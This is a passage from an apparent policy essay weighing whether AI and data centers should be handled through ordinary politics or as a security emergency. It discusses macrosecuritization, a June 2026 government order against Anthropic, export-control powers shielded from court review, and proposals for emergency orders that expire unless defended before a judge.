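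### Ordinary politics or a new emergency

Officials could stop presenting data centers as a matter of national survival, a change known as desecuritization. Congress and local governments could then treat a delay as one drawback among others and weigh it against cleaner air, lower bills or more time for safety research.

Desecuritization, or handling AI through ordinary politics instead of as a security threat, would not necessarily slow AI development. The permitting law came mostly out of ordinary politics, and it will probably speed up construction. Ordinary politics can also be too slow. If a developer discovered that its new model could disable power grids, the government would not want to wait for a committee hearing.

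People who fear AI more than they fear China sometimes propose treating AI itself as the threat, as Sanders did when he declared it a national emergency. Scholars call this "macrosecuritization" when the threat is to something larger than any one country, such as humanity. Treating AI this way could give the American and Chinese governments a shared reason to hold back. It could also repeat the faults of the race claim, because officials who think they are preventing extinction may also see hearings and lawsuits as obstacles.

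The government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 is an early warning. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it arbitrary and suspects it was partly a grudge, because the administration had been feuding with the company over limits on military uses of its models. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the administration's approach a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies without clear rules. According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the June order fits the administration's usual preference for broad executive discretion over ordinary procedures.

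These powers are also harder to challenge in court than the orders that kept coal plants open. The 2018 export control law exempts most decisions under it from public comment and the usual court review. Supporters of model licensing sometimes want further exemptions so regulators can keep up with the technology. Others have suggested classifying AI research like nuclear secrets, but enforcing this could mean stopping scientists from publishing, which would raise serious free-speech problems.

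A dangerous model may still justify quick action. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the June order laid out the basis of a workable system but did not make it mandatory. Congress could make it mandatory and publish the criteria for stopping a model. It could also make each emergency order expire after a few weeks unless the government defended it before a judge, who could examine classified evidence in private. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, so such a law might have some support in the industry.
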